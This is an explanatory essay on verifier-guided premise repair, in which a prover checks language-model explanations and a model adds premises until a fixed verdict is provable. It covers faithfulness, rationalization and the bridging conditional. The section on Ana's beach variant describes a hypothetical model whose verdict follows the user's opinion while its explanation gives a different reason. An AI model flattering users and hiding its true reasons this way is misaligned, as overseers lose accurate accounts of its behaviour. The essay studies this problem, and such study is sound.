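# When verifier-guided premise repair turns AI explanations into rationalizations

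## What premise repair, faithfulness and rationalization mean

Premise repair is a way of getting a language model to explain its conclusions. The model gives an answer and some reasons for it, and a second program uses strict logic to check whether the answer follows from the reasons. If it doesn't, the model adds or rewrites reasons until it does. The finished explanation has no logical gaps, but it may still be unclear whether the reasons influenced the answer or the model wrote them afterwards to fit it.

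In an invented example, Ana promised to return a book by Friday, but her brother fell ill. She nursed him through the weekend and returned the book on Monday. A user asks a language model what to make of this, and the model answers that Ana did wrong.

That answer is the verdict, the conclusion that needs explaining. In other settings it might be a diagnosis or a choice on a multiple-choice test. The facts of the story are premises, the statements an argument starts from. Premises entail a conclusion (logicians write ⊨) when the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The facts about Ana do not entail the verdict: someone could accept every word of the story and hold that she did nothing wrong, because the story contains no statement about what makes an act wrong. Two further premises close the gap:

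1. Ana promised to return the book by Friday.
2. She returned it on the Monday after.
3. Whoever promises to do a thing by a certain day, and does it later, breaks a promise.
4. Breaking a promise is wrong.

The argument concludes that Ana did wrong. Line 4 is the moral premise. Line 3 is so obvious that nobody would say it aloud, but a program that checks proofs needs it stated. The argument doesn't mention the brother, though a reader who thinks his illness excused Ana could add a premise saying so and argue that she did nothing wrong.

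The program that does the checking is a verifier. It may be a theorem prover, which searches for a derivation, or a constraint solver, which can look for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. Verifiers do not accept ordinary English, so a language model first translates the sentences into formal logic, a step called autoformalisation. Line 4 becomes something like ∀x (BreaksPromise(x) → DoesWrong(x)), which means that for every x, if x breaks a promise, x does wrong.

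Translating an explanation into logic can change its meaning a good deal. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) worked by hand through a school science question about which trait of bean plants the environment does not affect (the answer is seed type). The accompanying explanation included the sentence that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. For the argument to work, that sentence has to mean that the environment affects *only* those characteristics, which is a different claim. Even then, the proof failed until they added one more premise, connecting a change in the environment with the environment itself.

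Premise repair begins when the check fails. The model supplies a new premise, such as line 4, and the verifier runs again. Systems differ in how they get from the failed proof to the new premise. Often the verdict is fixed, meaning that the procedure may change the premises freely but not the conclusion. This reverses the order of a chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, so that the reasons come first, at least on the page.

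Reasoning from a conclusion back to premises that would support it is a form of abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces the pattern given by Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term: we observe a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Most philosophers now use the word for something more demanding, the judgement that one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals. In either sense, abduction doesn't guarantee that its conclusion is true. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Abduction* (2011), you hear that two friends who fell out badly have been jogging together, and you conclude that they made up. Then you learn that they are former business partners with money matters to settle, and the conclusion loses its support. Adding a premise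 to a valid deduction, by contrast, never makes it invalid.

Premise repair uses abduction to find line 4 and deduction to check the result. A completed proof shows that the conclusion would follow if line 4 were true, but it is not evidence that line 4 is true. Peirce's pattern also starts from an observed fact, and nobody has observed that Ana did wrong. That claim is in dispute, so it can hardly support the premise added to prove it.

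### Why ordinary explanations have gaps

If a friend says that Ana did wrong because she had promised the book by Friday, few listeners would find anything missing. Logicians would call the remark an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise. In Aristotle's example, saying that Doreius won at the Olympics is enough to show that he won a contest with a crown for its prize, since everybody knows that the Olympics award crowns. Such gaps are common. Hitchcock reports in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of a sample of arguments from scholarly books and 7.7% of a sample from calls to radio talk shows.

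People often leave a premise unsaid because stating what the listener already accepts wastes time, as Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) point out in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*. They annotated 1,482 tweets about vaccines and immigration, and one of the two patterns they single out as most frequent fits Ana's case: action A is wrong; X did A; so X acted wrongly and deserves condemnation. Their example, like the friend's remark, omits the first statement. Leaving a weak premise unsaid can also protect it from challenge. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a study of Italian campaign slogans in which voters let contestable claims pass when the slogans only implied them, but resisted the same claims when pilot versions stated them outright. This is the best argument for premise repair, which makes "breaking a promise is wrong" explicit so that someone can object to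 it.

Purpose-written explanations do somewhat better than talk radio, though not well. Valentino and colleagues sampled 100 explanations from each of three human-written collections that researchers use to train and test AI systems. On average, 42% were logically valid, and about half of those contained premises the proof did not need. Another 26% lacked a premise that a reasonable person would grant, 11% contained a plain logical error, and in the remaining 20% or so the annotators could find no argument. When annotators classified the same explanations, they agreed on the category only 72% of the time, so the finer divisions are rough. The size of the 26% group still matters, because those are the explanations that adding a premise would repair.

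Hitchcock objects to calling the premise *missing*, because people who argue this way are not aware of having left anything out, even when they are reasoning something through for themselves. On Hitchcock's view there was no gap, and an analyst who adds a premise has made something new. Govier argues, in a chapter also called *The Problem of Missing Premises*, that a reconstruction may seem clear and cogent without accurately representing what the arguer meant. Pastor and Oostdijk require their reconstructions to entail the conclusion, but they treat entailment only as a test of completeness. A reconstruction can pass that test and still misread the text. If this can happen with a human speaker, whom one can at least ask, there is no reason to expect better with a language model.

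### Valid, true, plausible, faithful

An explanation can be good in several ways, four of which are useful to distinguish. It is valid if its premises, together with the facts of the case, entail the verdict. One explanation in Valentino and colleagues' sample reads, in full, "A violin is an instrument". It is valid because, together with the fact that a woman is playing the violin, it entails that she is playing an instrument. An explanation is true if its premises are true. A valid explanation can still have a false premise. If Ana returned a book on a Monday, the premise "Returning a book on a Monday is wrong" entails that she did wrong, even though the premise is false.

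The other two properties are plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output. Much of the field uses these definitions, which come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A faithful explanation of the verdict on Ana gives the considerations that produced it, even if they are silly. If a model did use the Monday rule and its explanation gave that rule as the reason, the explanation would be faithful, but also false and unconvincing.

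Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down further into three conditions. Each stated step has to matter, so that replacing it with its opposite could change the answer, the answer has to depend on the stated reasoning, and the reasoning has to include everything that was causally important. They add that the steps should meet ordinary standards of good reasoning, but they don't strictly require this, since a model can reason badly and report it correctly. They also don't require a record of every internal computation. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that any explanation people can use is an approximation that loses something, so faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree.

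Some researchers use "faithful" differently, to describe an output that sticks to the text the user supplied. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a regular source of confusion. An explanation that wrongly had Ana returning the book on Tuesday would be unfaithful to the story, but it could still be faithful to the model's reasoning if the model had worked from the same mistake.

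In a variant of this case, Ana's brother is in good health. She spent the weekend at the beach, didn't bother to return the book, and took it back on Monday. The user who describes this adds, "I think she behaved badly." The model answers that Ana did wrong, and explains that she broke a promise without any excuse and that doing so is wrong. This explanation is valid once the definition of promise-breaking is added. Its premises are true, at least to the extent that moral premises can be, and most readers will find it convincing.

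But suppose the model's verdicts on such questions simply follow the opinion the user expresses. If we delete the user's remark, the model clears Ana. If we keep the remark but remove the promise from the story, the model still condemns her. The remark therefore produced the verdict, but the explanation omits it and is almost entirely about the promise, which had no effect.

An explanation of this kind is a rationalization, which is a justification composed for a verdict reached on other grounds and presented as its reason. Psychologists call it confabulation when a person sincerely gives a false account of their own reasons. An explanation is not a rationalization just because it comes after the verdict, since people often state the rule they were following only afterwards, and sometimes they get it right. So a repair loop finding line 4 after the verdict does not settle whether the model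 had used something like line 4 to reach it.

### Whether the verdict is justified, and why the model gave it

Someone who asks for the reason behind a verdict may want to know what supports it or what led to it. Philosophers of action have long distinguished normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, for which the agent acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity may be an excellent reason for the tax, but the government may have introduced it because a few ministers own stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit. This motive doesn't make the tax a worse policy, but knowing about it would help a citizen predict what the government will do next.

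Zhou and Joachims (2023) call an account of an AI system's decision a "justification" when its purpose is to defend the decision, and reserve "explanation" for a good-faith description of the system that made it. The account in the beach case is fine as a justification but fails as an explanation of the model.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) accept that after-the-fact explanations of opaque models are rationalizations, and conclude that we should stop asking for them. They argue that people can trust a model without understanding it if it is reliable and its decisions can be justified, just as people trust paracetamol even though how it works is still partly unclear. They compare this to an appeals court, which examines the reasons a trial judge gave without asking what really moved the judge. This seems right for a single verdict. If I only want to know whether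 Ana did wrong, I can judge the argument from her promise on its merits, whoever or whatever produced it.

Two examples from Babic and colleagues make their position harder to hold for anyone supervising a system over many cases. They concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to the appeals court. They also imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it marks down patients who drive red sports cars. They use the example to show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it. It does show this, but the distrust is deserved and comes from learning which factors the algorithm used. A well-argued justification for each allocation would never have mentioned the car. They would reply that one should also study the pattern of outcomes. That is sound advice, but it would expose this flaw only if someone thought to compare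 patients by the cars they drive.

An overseer, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to deploy an AI system, correct it or rely on its next answer, is constantly in this position. An overseer who read the explanation in the beach case would wrongly expect the model to condemn people who break promises for no good reason and to spare people who never promised anything. Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The car reports no obstacles ahead in its written reasoning, so the engineers look for the wrong fault. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

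Researchers make this mistake too. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent research papers that used chains of thought, and 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on the chain as a true account of the model's reasoning to support a central claim.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need an explanation. They say such judgements measure plausibility instead. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, acknowledges. A verifier cannot judge faithfulness either, since its only inputs are the premises and the conclusion. It will pass the beach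 explanation whether the model that produced it responds to broken promises or to the user's opinion.

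## How a failed proof is turned into a new premise

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) built Explanation-Refiner, an early premise-repair system, to correct explanations that people had written for questions with known answers. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* describes the system in enough detail to follow each step. Explanation-Refiner's language models are now old, but its successors keep the basic design, and the same group's Logic-Explainer applies a similar loop to moral verdicts like the one on Ana.

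The questions come from the three collections that Valentino and colleagues had annotated by hand, 100 from each. Each e-SNLI item pairs a short description of a scene with a second sentence that follows from it. QASC and WorldTree contain multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. An e-SNLI explanation is one sentence, while a WorldTree explanation can have up to 16.

Each item has three parts: a premise p, which gives the facts of the case, an explanation E, which is a set of sentences, and a hypothesis h, which is the verdict. The system's target is

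p ∪ E ⊨ h

which means that, given the facts, E is a valid explanation of the verdict.

For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers made h by joining the question to its correct answer. In the bean-plant question, h would state that the environment does not affect a bean plant's seed type. The loop can rewrite E many times, but no line of its pseudocode alters h. Because h comes from the answer key and not from a model, a finished explanation in these experiments can at most help show whether the answer is justified, and can't explain why a model gave its answer.

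### One pass through the loop

1. A language model translates p, E and h into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Each sentence of E becomes an axiom, meaning a statement that Isabelle takes as true. The premise becomes the assumption of a theorem, and h becomes the thing to be shown.
2. Isabelle checks that the translation is well formed. If there are syntax errors, the model receives the error messages and has up to three attempts at fixing them.
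3. The model writes a rough argument from p and E to h in English, notes which sentences of E it needs, and turns the argument into a formal proof.
4. Isabelle checks the proof. If every step goes through, the loop stops and E counts as logically valid.
5. If a step fails, the system takes the first error and drops any sentences of E that the argument didn't use. It then gives the model the failed step, the error message and the rough argument, along with p, E and h. The model writes a new E, and the next pass begins with a fresh translation.

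The researchers allowed up to ten rounds. Each time the model writes a new premise, its input includes h, the conclusion the argument has to reach.

The violin explanation from the previous section shows what a successful check looks like. The premise describes a smiling woman playing the violin in front of a turquoise background, and h is that a woman is playing an instrument. The translation treats an action as a thing in its own right, with an agent who performs it and a patient that undergoes it. Without the smile and the background, the theory comes to this:

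- Premise: Woman(x) ∧ Violin(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y)
- Explanation: ∀z (Violin(z) → Instrument(z))
- To be shown: there are some x, y and e such that Woman(x) ∧ Instrument(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y)

Here e is an event of playing, x is the woman and y is the violin. The axiom lets us infer Instrument(y) from Violin(y), and everything else carries over from the premise. Without the axiom, Isabelle would reject the step to Instrument(y), because "Violin" and "Instrument" are unrelated labels to a prover. A model given the rejected step could work out almost exactly what to add.

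Another e-SNLI item needed two rewrites. The premise p describes a woman perusing a photo album, and the hypothesis h is "There is a lady with a book". The human explanation was that the lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. After the first proof failed, the model split this explanation into two general statements, that a woman can be called a lady and that a photo album is a type of book. The proof failed again because nothing connected *perusing* an album with being *with* it. The model then added that a woman who peruses a photo album is with a book, and Isabelle accepted the proof. This added statement is broadly true, but it comes close to restating the step from p to h.

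### When the explanation was not the problem

Isabelle reports where a proof failed, but it can be hard to tell why. A premise may be missing, the translation may have used two names for one thing, the model may have drafted a bad proof of something provable, or the prover may have reached its 65-second time limit. Explanation-Refiner handles syntax errors separately but responds to every other failure by rewriting the explanation.

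In one item, the premise describes a bartender dressed in all black, and h is "A person in black". The human explanation reads "A bartender, who is a person, is wearing black", which few readers would find incomplete. The model translated it as the claim that *some* bartender is a person and is black, and the formal version of h follows from that claim alone. But in its proof, the model applied the claim to the particular bartender in the premise, who may not be the one the claim is about. Isabelle rejected the proof, and the system recorded the explanation as invalid even though a valid proof existed.

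The model then wrote "If a person is wearing black, then the person is in black". This failed too, because the new translation of the premise contained an event of dressing, while the rule was about wearing. On the next attempt the model changed "wearing" to "dressed in", and the proof succeeded. Neither rewrite helps a human reader. The formal version of h also changed, because the model retranslates everything on each attempt, so the verdict is fixed only in its English wording.

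An experiment by Quan and colleagues suggests that translation problems were common. When the open model Llama2-70b did every step, the system successfully refined 7% of e-SNLI explanations. When GPT-4 did the translating and Llama2-70b still wrote the proofs and new premises, the rate rose to 65%. Stronger models gained less from this change. Using GPT-4 to translate for GPT-3.5 raised the rate from 44% to 48% on QASC and from 29% to 34% on WorldTree.

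Translation also makes the original explanations look worse than they were. Valentino and colleagues, translating by hand, had judged 63% of their e-SNLI explanations valid, 25% of those from QASC and 39% of those from WorldTree. When GPT-4 translated the explanations and wrote the proofs, Isabelle accepted 36%, 12% and 2% on the first pass. The researchers chose both sets of items by the same method, though the items may not be identical. Some of the difference must come from people reading charitably, such as by adding an "only" to the sentence about acquired characteristics. But Quan and colleagues say that syntax errors often caused the low initial rates. So when a proof that failed at first later succeeds, the explanation may have gained a premise it lacked, or the model may only have translated it better.

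### Proof sketches and local repair

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) tackled several of these problems with a successor, Faithful-Refiner. The model now parses each sentence into subject, verb and object before translating it, which helps it keep track of who did what to whom. It also checks its quantifiers (words like "all" and "some") against general knowledge to catch axioms such as "all animals are mammals". Isabelle then tries to prove a falsehood from the axioms. If it succeeds, the axioms contradict one another, and the model has to revise them because anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of h from such axioms would be worthless.

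Faithful-Refiner also relies less on the model's skill at writing proofs. It first has Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes a problem to several automatic provers, attempt the whole theorem. This step could have found a proof for the first bartender explanation. The model writes a proof sketch only if Sledgehammer finds nothing. The sketch lists intermediate claims with their justifications left blank, and Sledgehammer then tries to fill them in one at a time.

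To prepare the sketch, the model extracts the if-then relations in the explanation, and an ordinary logic program works out what else follows from them. For example, if rain makes the grass wet, and children can't play outside when the grass is wet, then children can't play outside when it rains.

In the example that Quan and colleagues use to illustrate a failed sketch, a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench with newlyweds behind them. The hypothesis is "People outside", and the explanation is that a man and woman are at the park. The sketch runs as follows:

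1. There are a man and a woman. (This follows from the premise.)
2. They are at the park. (This follows from the explanation.)
3. So they are people, and they are outside.

The provers complete the first two steps but fail at the third because the theory has no premise connecting being at a park with being outside, and none stating that men and women are people. Both missing premises are as obvious as the definition of promise-breaking in the argument about Ana. The failed step goes back to the model, which might add "Whoever is at a park is outside" and "Men and women are people" on the next pass. The first isn't strictly true, since someone at a park may be inside a café or toilet, but Isabelle would accept both.

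Without the failed step, the model has to guess which premise the proof needs. When Quan and colleagues withheld that step and reported only whether the theorem was provable, the share of WorldTree explanations that GPT-4o brought to a completed proof fell from 56% to 17%. For DeepSeek-V3, it fell from 73% to 41%.

Long explanations were still hard to repair, because both systems rework the whole explanation when a single step fails and may damage parts that were sound. *Decompose-and-Formalise* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, January 2026) introduced LLM-TP Tree, which repairs explanations piece by piece. A model first takes the premises and the final conclusion, h, proposes intermediate conclusions, and arranges all of these statements in an entailment tree. The premises are the leaves, h is the root, and each statement should follow from those beneath it. For example, "Humans are mammals"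 and "Mammals are animals" would sit below "Humans are animals".

The model next splits each sentence into the simplest statements it contains, and a separate classifier discards any that don't follow from the original. The model then translates each statement into logic in stages. It writes the general logical form, then fills in the things the statement is about, then the events, and finally who did what in each event. Isabelle checks the tree from the leaves upwards, and each intermediate conclusion it proves can support the level above. When a step fails, the model rewrites only the sentences involved in it, and Isabelle checks the step again.

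LLM-TP Tree keeps more of the original reasoning in place than Explanation-Refiner or Faithful-Refiner. EntailmentBank is a collection of multi-step explanations, each with a human-annotated structure. Among explanations whose annotated proofs were five levels deep, and which the systems successfully repaired, the completed proofs averaged about three levels with Explanation-Refiner, 3.6 with Faithful-Refiner and 4.8 with LLM-TP Tree. A shorter proof can be good, but if a new premise covers several steps at once, the reader loses the intermediate reasoning the explanation was meant to supply.

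### How often repair succeeds

The figures below give the percentage of explanations for which Isabelle accepted a proof, first without any repair and then after it.

| System | Model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree | EntailmentBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner (2024) | GPT-4 | 36 → 84 | 12 → 55 | 2 → 37 | – |
| Explanation-Refiner (2025 rerun) | DeepSeek-V3 | 25 → 69 | 4 → 38 | 3 → 31 | – |
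| Faithful-Refiner (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | 41 → 95 | 17 → 90 | 7 → 73 | – |
| Explanation-Refiner (2026 rerun) | Qwen3-max | – | – | – | 17 → 28 |
| Faithful-Refiner (2026 rerun) | Qwen3-max | – | – | – | 22 → 52 |
| LLM-TP Tree (2026) | Qwen3-max | – | – | – | 23 → 79 |

The reruns are the most informative comparisons because they hold the model constant. With DeepSeek-V3, the changes in Faithful-Refiner more than doubled the final rate on QASC and WorldTree. On EntailmentBank, LLM-TP Tree reached a final rate between 69% and 79% with all five models Quan and colleagues tried. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 21% to 70%. Comparisons across papers are less reliable. In the 2025 rerun with GPT-4o, the original Explanation-Refiner reached only 71%, 26% and 13% on the first three collections, well below what the 2024 paper reported with GPT-4.

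All these numbers measure how often a proof was completed. They don't measure how often the added premises were true or, since the verdicts in the first three collections were right from the start, how often the verdict was right. Whether the premises are true needs separate checks, such as the human ratings in the 2024 study or the plausibility critics that *PEIRCE* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) combined with a prover.

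Results on QASC suggest that completing a proof can involve much more than repairing the original argument. Valentino and colleagues read a sample of QASC explanations and judged 25% valid and another 22% missing only a reasonable premise. In 35% they found no argument and no obvious premise that would supply one, and the remaining 18% contained a logical error. Faithful-Refiner completed proofs for 90% of a sample drawn by the same method. It can replace sentences and add several at once, so it isn't limited to the 47% that human readers judged valid or missing only a premise. But for many of these items it must have written a new argument for the answer, because the original explanation contained little argument to repair.

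Mistranslation can also help a proof succeed. Quan and colleagues sort translation errors into four types. Isabelle usually catches syntax errors but misses the other three, in which the model gets an implication wrong, confuses "all" with "some", or puts a variable in the wrong place, for instance by swapping the agent and the patient. These errors produce a well-formed formula whose meaning differs from that of the original sentence.

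One of Faithful-Refiner's successes is an example of this. The hypothesis, from WorldTree, is that a forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland. The first proof failed, so the model added that a forest fire is a kind of wildfire, among other changes, and the new proof succeeded. It relied on a sentence stating that natural disasters *can* cause animals to leave an environment, but in the formal version every natural disaster makes every animal leave every environment. Taken literally, this axiom implies that a wildfire in Portugal makes all the deer leave Canada's forests. The proof doesn't use the sentence about fire harming living things, because showing that the deer leave is enough to establish that they die or leave.

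When Quan and colleagues switched off Faithful-Refiner's review of quantifiers, DeepSeek-V3's completion rates barely changed, going from 95% to 96% on e-SNLI, from 90% to 93% on QASC and from 73% to 70% on WorldTree. But human checkers found more quantifier errors without the review, and 38% of the WorldTree theories they sampled had one. Completion rates alone therefore understate the review's value.

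### The missing test on wrong answers

None of the three papers reports how often the loop completes a proof when the verdict is wrong. For Explanation-Refiner and Faithful-Refiner, this is because of the test items chosen. The multiple-choice hypotheses contain the correct answer, and the e-SNLI pairs come from a sampling method that Valentino and colleagues applied only to pairs where the second sentence follows from the first.

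LLM-TP Tree is harder to assess because it is unclear what the system tried to prove when a statement was false. Besides EntailmentBank, Quan and colleagues tested its repairs on three sets of logic problems that label statements as true or false, and they left out statements whose truth the premises don't settle. They define a contradiction as a case where the prover can derive the negation of h, but their repair algorithm has only h as its goal, and they don't report separate results for true and false statements. Two of the models scored 100% on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial puzzles about fictional entities. If the system tried to prove the negation whenever a statement was false, it was again working towards the correct answer. If it tried to prove the statement itself, a score of 100% would mean that repair had proved every false statement in the sample.

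The same paper separately tests answer accuracy, using problems that include 225 from one collection, 75 of which have "unknown" as the correct label. LLM-TP Tree did better there than two other prover-based systems, although ordinary chain-of-thought prompting sometimes beat it. These results are useful evidence about whether the system picks the right label, but the test didn't measure how often repair would succeed if someone gave the system the wrong one.

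The missing control would be easy to run by building h from a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and allowing the same number of rounds. In the bean-plant question, a wrong h would state that the environment does not affect leaf colour. The repaired explanation for the correct answer says that seed type is an inherited characteristic, that inherited characteristics are not acquired, and that the environment affects only acquired characteristics. Replacing "seed type" with "leaf colour" in the first premise gives "leaf colour is an inherited characteristic", which does not sound absurd and makes the wrong answer provable.

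How much a completed proof should raise our confidence in a verdict depends on how often the loop also completes proofs for wrong verdicts, which is unreported. Suppose half the verdicts that enter the loop are right, and the loop completes a proof for 95% of those, as Faithful-Refiner did on e-SNLI. If it also completes a proof for 90% of the wrong verdicts, a verdict with a completed proof has a 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, chance of being right, barely above the initial 50%. If it completes a proof for only 10% of the wrong verdicts, the chance is about 90%. The results in the table are compatible with either rate.

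The rate may be high. Valentino and colleagues also had their annotators look for questions with more than one plausible answer where the explanation gave no reason to prefer the correct one. They found this in 49% of QASC items and 27% of WorldTree items. If the human explanations often fail to distinguish the right answer from other plausible ones, one shouldn't assume that repaired versions succeed.

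Other researchers have started to build tests of this kind for related systems. In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn that a wrong answer validly derived from a premise that misrepresents its source is just as convincing as one supported by made-up reasoning. Their test set contains 240 legal questions that each need two to four steps, including some where a link in the middle of the chain is broken and the conclusion no longer follows. They also bar a model from entering the conclusion, or any intermediate step, as a fact from the source. A system that supplied the missing link would fail this test, but Explanation-Refiner is designed to supply missing links.

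Another safeguard is to consider the opposite verdict. *Prove What You Can* (2026) requires a language model to state what would make a claim true and what would make it false before it gives a verdict. Each step of its proof may cite only the given premises or earlier steps. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a model trained to work with a constraint solver. On a puzzle about animals, adding axioms that certain categories don't overlap made the conclusion look inevitable, but further queries showed that its negation also followed, because the enlarged premises were inconsistent. The trained model correctly answered "uncertain", noting that nothing in the puzzle made rabbits and turtles separate categories. The untrained version gave the wrong answer because of axioms it had added.

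A repair loop could borrow this idea by running twice for the same number of rounds, once to find premises for h and once to find premises for its negation. If both runs regularly ended in a completed proof, a completed proof of h would be no reason to believe h. Faithful-Refiner's check for contradictions couldn't replace the second run, because each run could end with premises that are consistent among themselves.

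## Why a premise that completes the proof can almost always be found

A loop that ran once for a verdict and once for its opposite could often complete a proof both times, and elementary logic explains why. Let S stand for the facts of the case, all joined by "and", and let v stand for the verdict. If S does not entail v, the loop needs another premise, and this one always works:

S → v

The bridging conditional is the premise "if these facts hold, then this verdict holds". In Ana's case, it would be "if Ana promised to return the book by Friday, nursed her sick brother through the weekend and returned the book on Monday, then she did wrong". From the facts S and the conditional S → v, a verifier can derive the verdict v in a single step. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) introduces premise repair with an example of this form.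 A forecast of rain doesn't entail that you should take an umbrella, but it does once we add "if the forecast is rain, you should take an umbrella".

Adding a conditional from the premises to the conclusion makes any argument valid, however bad it is. Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, tries this on the argument that Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia because two plus two equals four. With the conditional added, the argument is valid, and on the usual logical reading of "if" its premises are true. But the only way to show that the conditional is true is to show that Ulan Bator is the capital, which the argument was supposed to prove.

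The new premise is also consistent with the facts, unless they refute the verdict. Accepting S and S → v is equivalent to accepting S and v, which conflict only if S entails not-v. Likewise, S → not-v is consistent with the facts unless they entail v. So if the facts entail neither v nor not-v, one consistent set of premises proves v and another proves not-v.

Logicians who study abduction often require more than entailment and consistency. *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation* (2026) proposes two further minimum conditions, that neither the background facts alone nor the added hypothesis alone should entail the conclusion. The condition on the hypothesis rules out explaining that Ana did wrong by adding the premise "Ana did wrong". The bridging conditional normally meets both conditions, because by itself it leaves open whether the facts hold. But for someone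 who already accepts the facts, the conditional is true exactly when v is true, so adding it is equivalent to adding the verdict.

A search for premises can fail if it may only add premises from a set fixed in advance. *Compilability of Abduction* defines an abduction problem partly by the set of facts we would accept as first causes of the observation. A program that has to explain a fault using only such a set may find no explanation. Explanation-Refiner and its successors have no such restriction, so the model may write any sentence as a new premise.

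### Two explanations of Ana's case

A bare bridging conditional looks suspicious, and a capable model would rarely offer one. It can do better for either verdict. Here is a case against Ana:

1. Whoever promises to do a thing by a certain day, and does it later, breaks a promise.
2. Breaking a promise is wrong unless it was impossible to keep.
3. Even while nursing her brother, Ana could have got the book back by Friday, if only by sending it with someone else.

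With the facts of the story, these premises entail that Ana did wrong. And here is a case for her:

1. A promise to return a book by a certain day is a minor promise.
2. A brother is a close relative.
3. Whoever puts off keeping a minor promise while nursing a sick close relative does nothing wrong.

These premises entail that she did nothing wrong. Each set is consistent with the story, and a thoughtful person could defend either. A verifier would accept both proofs, perhaps after another definition or two is added. The two sets differ on what excuses a broken promise, and nothing in the story settles which is right.

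Feng and Hunter rely on models being able to argue in more than one direction. They give DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and ask for two short chains of reasoning, one from the premise to the claim and one from the same premise to something that contradicts the claim or is neutral about it. They use the second chain to test whether their system can pick out the premises that really support the claim. Their pipeline shows that researchers can get the material for such a test with a single prompt. It doesn't measure how easily models can argue both sides, because Feng and Hunter don't report how often the second chain reached an outright contradiction.

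### The weakest premise that works

The bridging conditional is the weakest possible repair, in the sense that every other successful repair entails it. If the facts S and a set of added premises A together entail v, then in any situation where A is true, either v is true or some statement in S is false. The conditional "if S, then v" is true in both cases, so A entails it.

- If S is also true in that situation, then v is true, because S and A entail it. So S → v is true.
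- If S is false in that situation, S → v is true anyway. In classical logic, a conditional is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false.

Either way, S → v is true wherever A is true, which is what it means for A to entail S → v.

The general idea is the weakest sufficient condition, which *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) takes from earlier work by Lin. Given some background assumptions, it is a condition that suffices for a statement and follows from every other condition that suffices. The definition also fixes the vocabulary the conditions can use, which matters in moral cases. The story doesn't use any words for right and wrong, so no set of added premises consistent with it could prove that Ana did wrong unless at least one of them used such words.

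It follows that every successful explanation of a verdict, good or bad, entails the bridging conditional. This is true of both the case against Ana and the silly rule that returning a book on a Monday is wrong. An explanation can add something only through what its premises imply beyond this conditional. "Breaking a promise is wrong unless it was impossible to keep" also applies to a builder who doesn't turn up and a father who misses a school play, so we can check whether it gives the right answer in those cases. The Monday rule also has implications for other cases, but they are absurd.

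Hitchcock uses a similar point to explain how people criticise arguments. Suppose someone argues that the contraceptive Depo-Provera is safe because it is effective. If Depo-Provera is in fact safe, the bridging conditional is true, yet the argument is plainly bad. We can show this by mentioning the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that was effective but not safe. That reply would be irrelevant if the argument depended only on a conditional about Depo-Provera, so Hitchcock concludes that the argument assumes that any effective contraceptive is safe. Someone defending Ana could similarly mention a surgeon who misses a promised lunch to operate on an accident victim. The surgeon could have kept the promise, so premise 2 of the case against Ana implies that the surgeon did wrong too, but this reply doesn't challenge the bridging conditional, which is only about Ana.

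How far to generalise an argument is a matter of judgement. One of Hitchcock's examples is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. It seems fair to object that the same reasoning would have legalised heroin in the nineteenth century, when opium was legal, but unfair to object that it would legalise driving without a seat belt, which is no more dangerous than hang-gliding, because the argument was about drugs. Hitchcock uses context and plausibility to decide how far to generalise. A verifier has access to neither, so it can't tell whether a model's new premise is too broad or too narrow.

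Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, treats the bridging conditional as a claim people already make whenever they argue from premises to a conclusion. A general principle, such as "all men are mortal" in the argument that Elvis is mortal, instead supports that claim. On this view, a loop that adds only the bridging conditional spells out the step the model had already taken but gives no reason to accept it.

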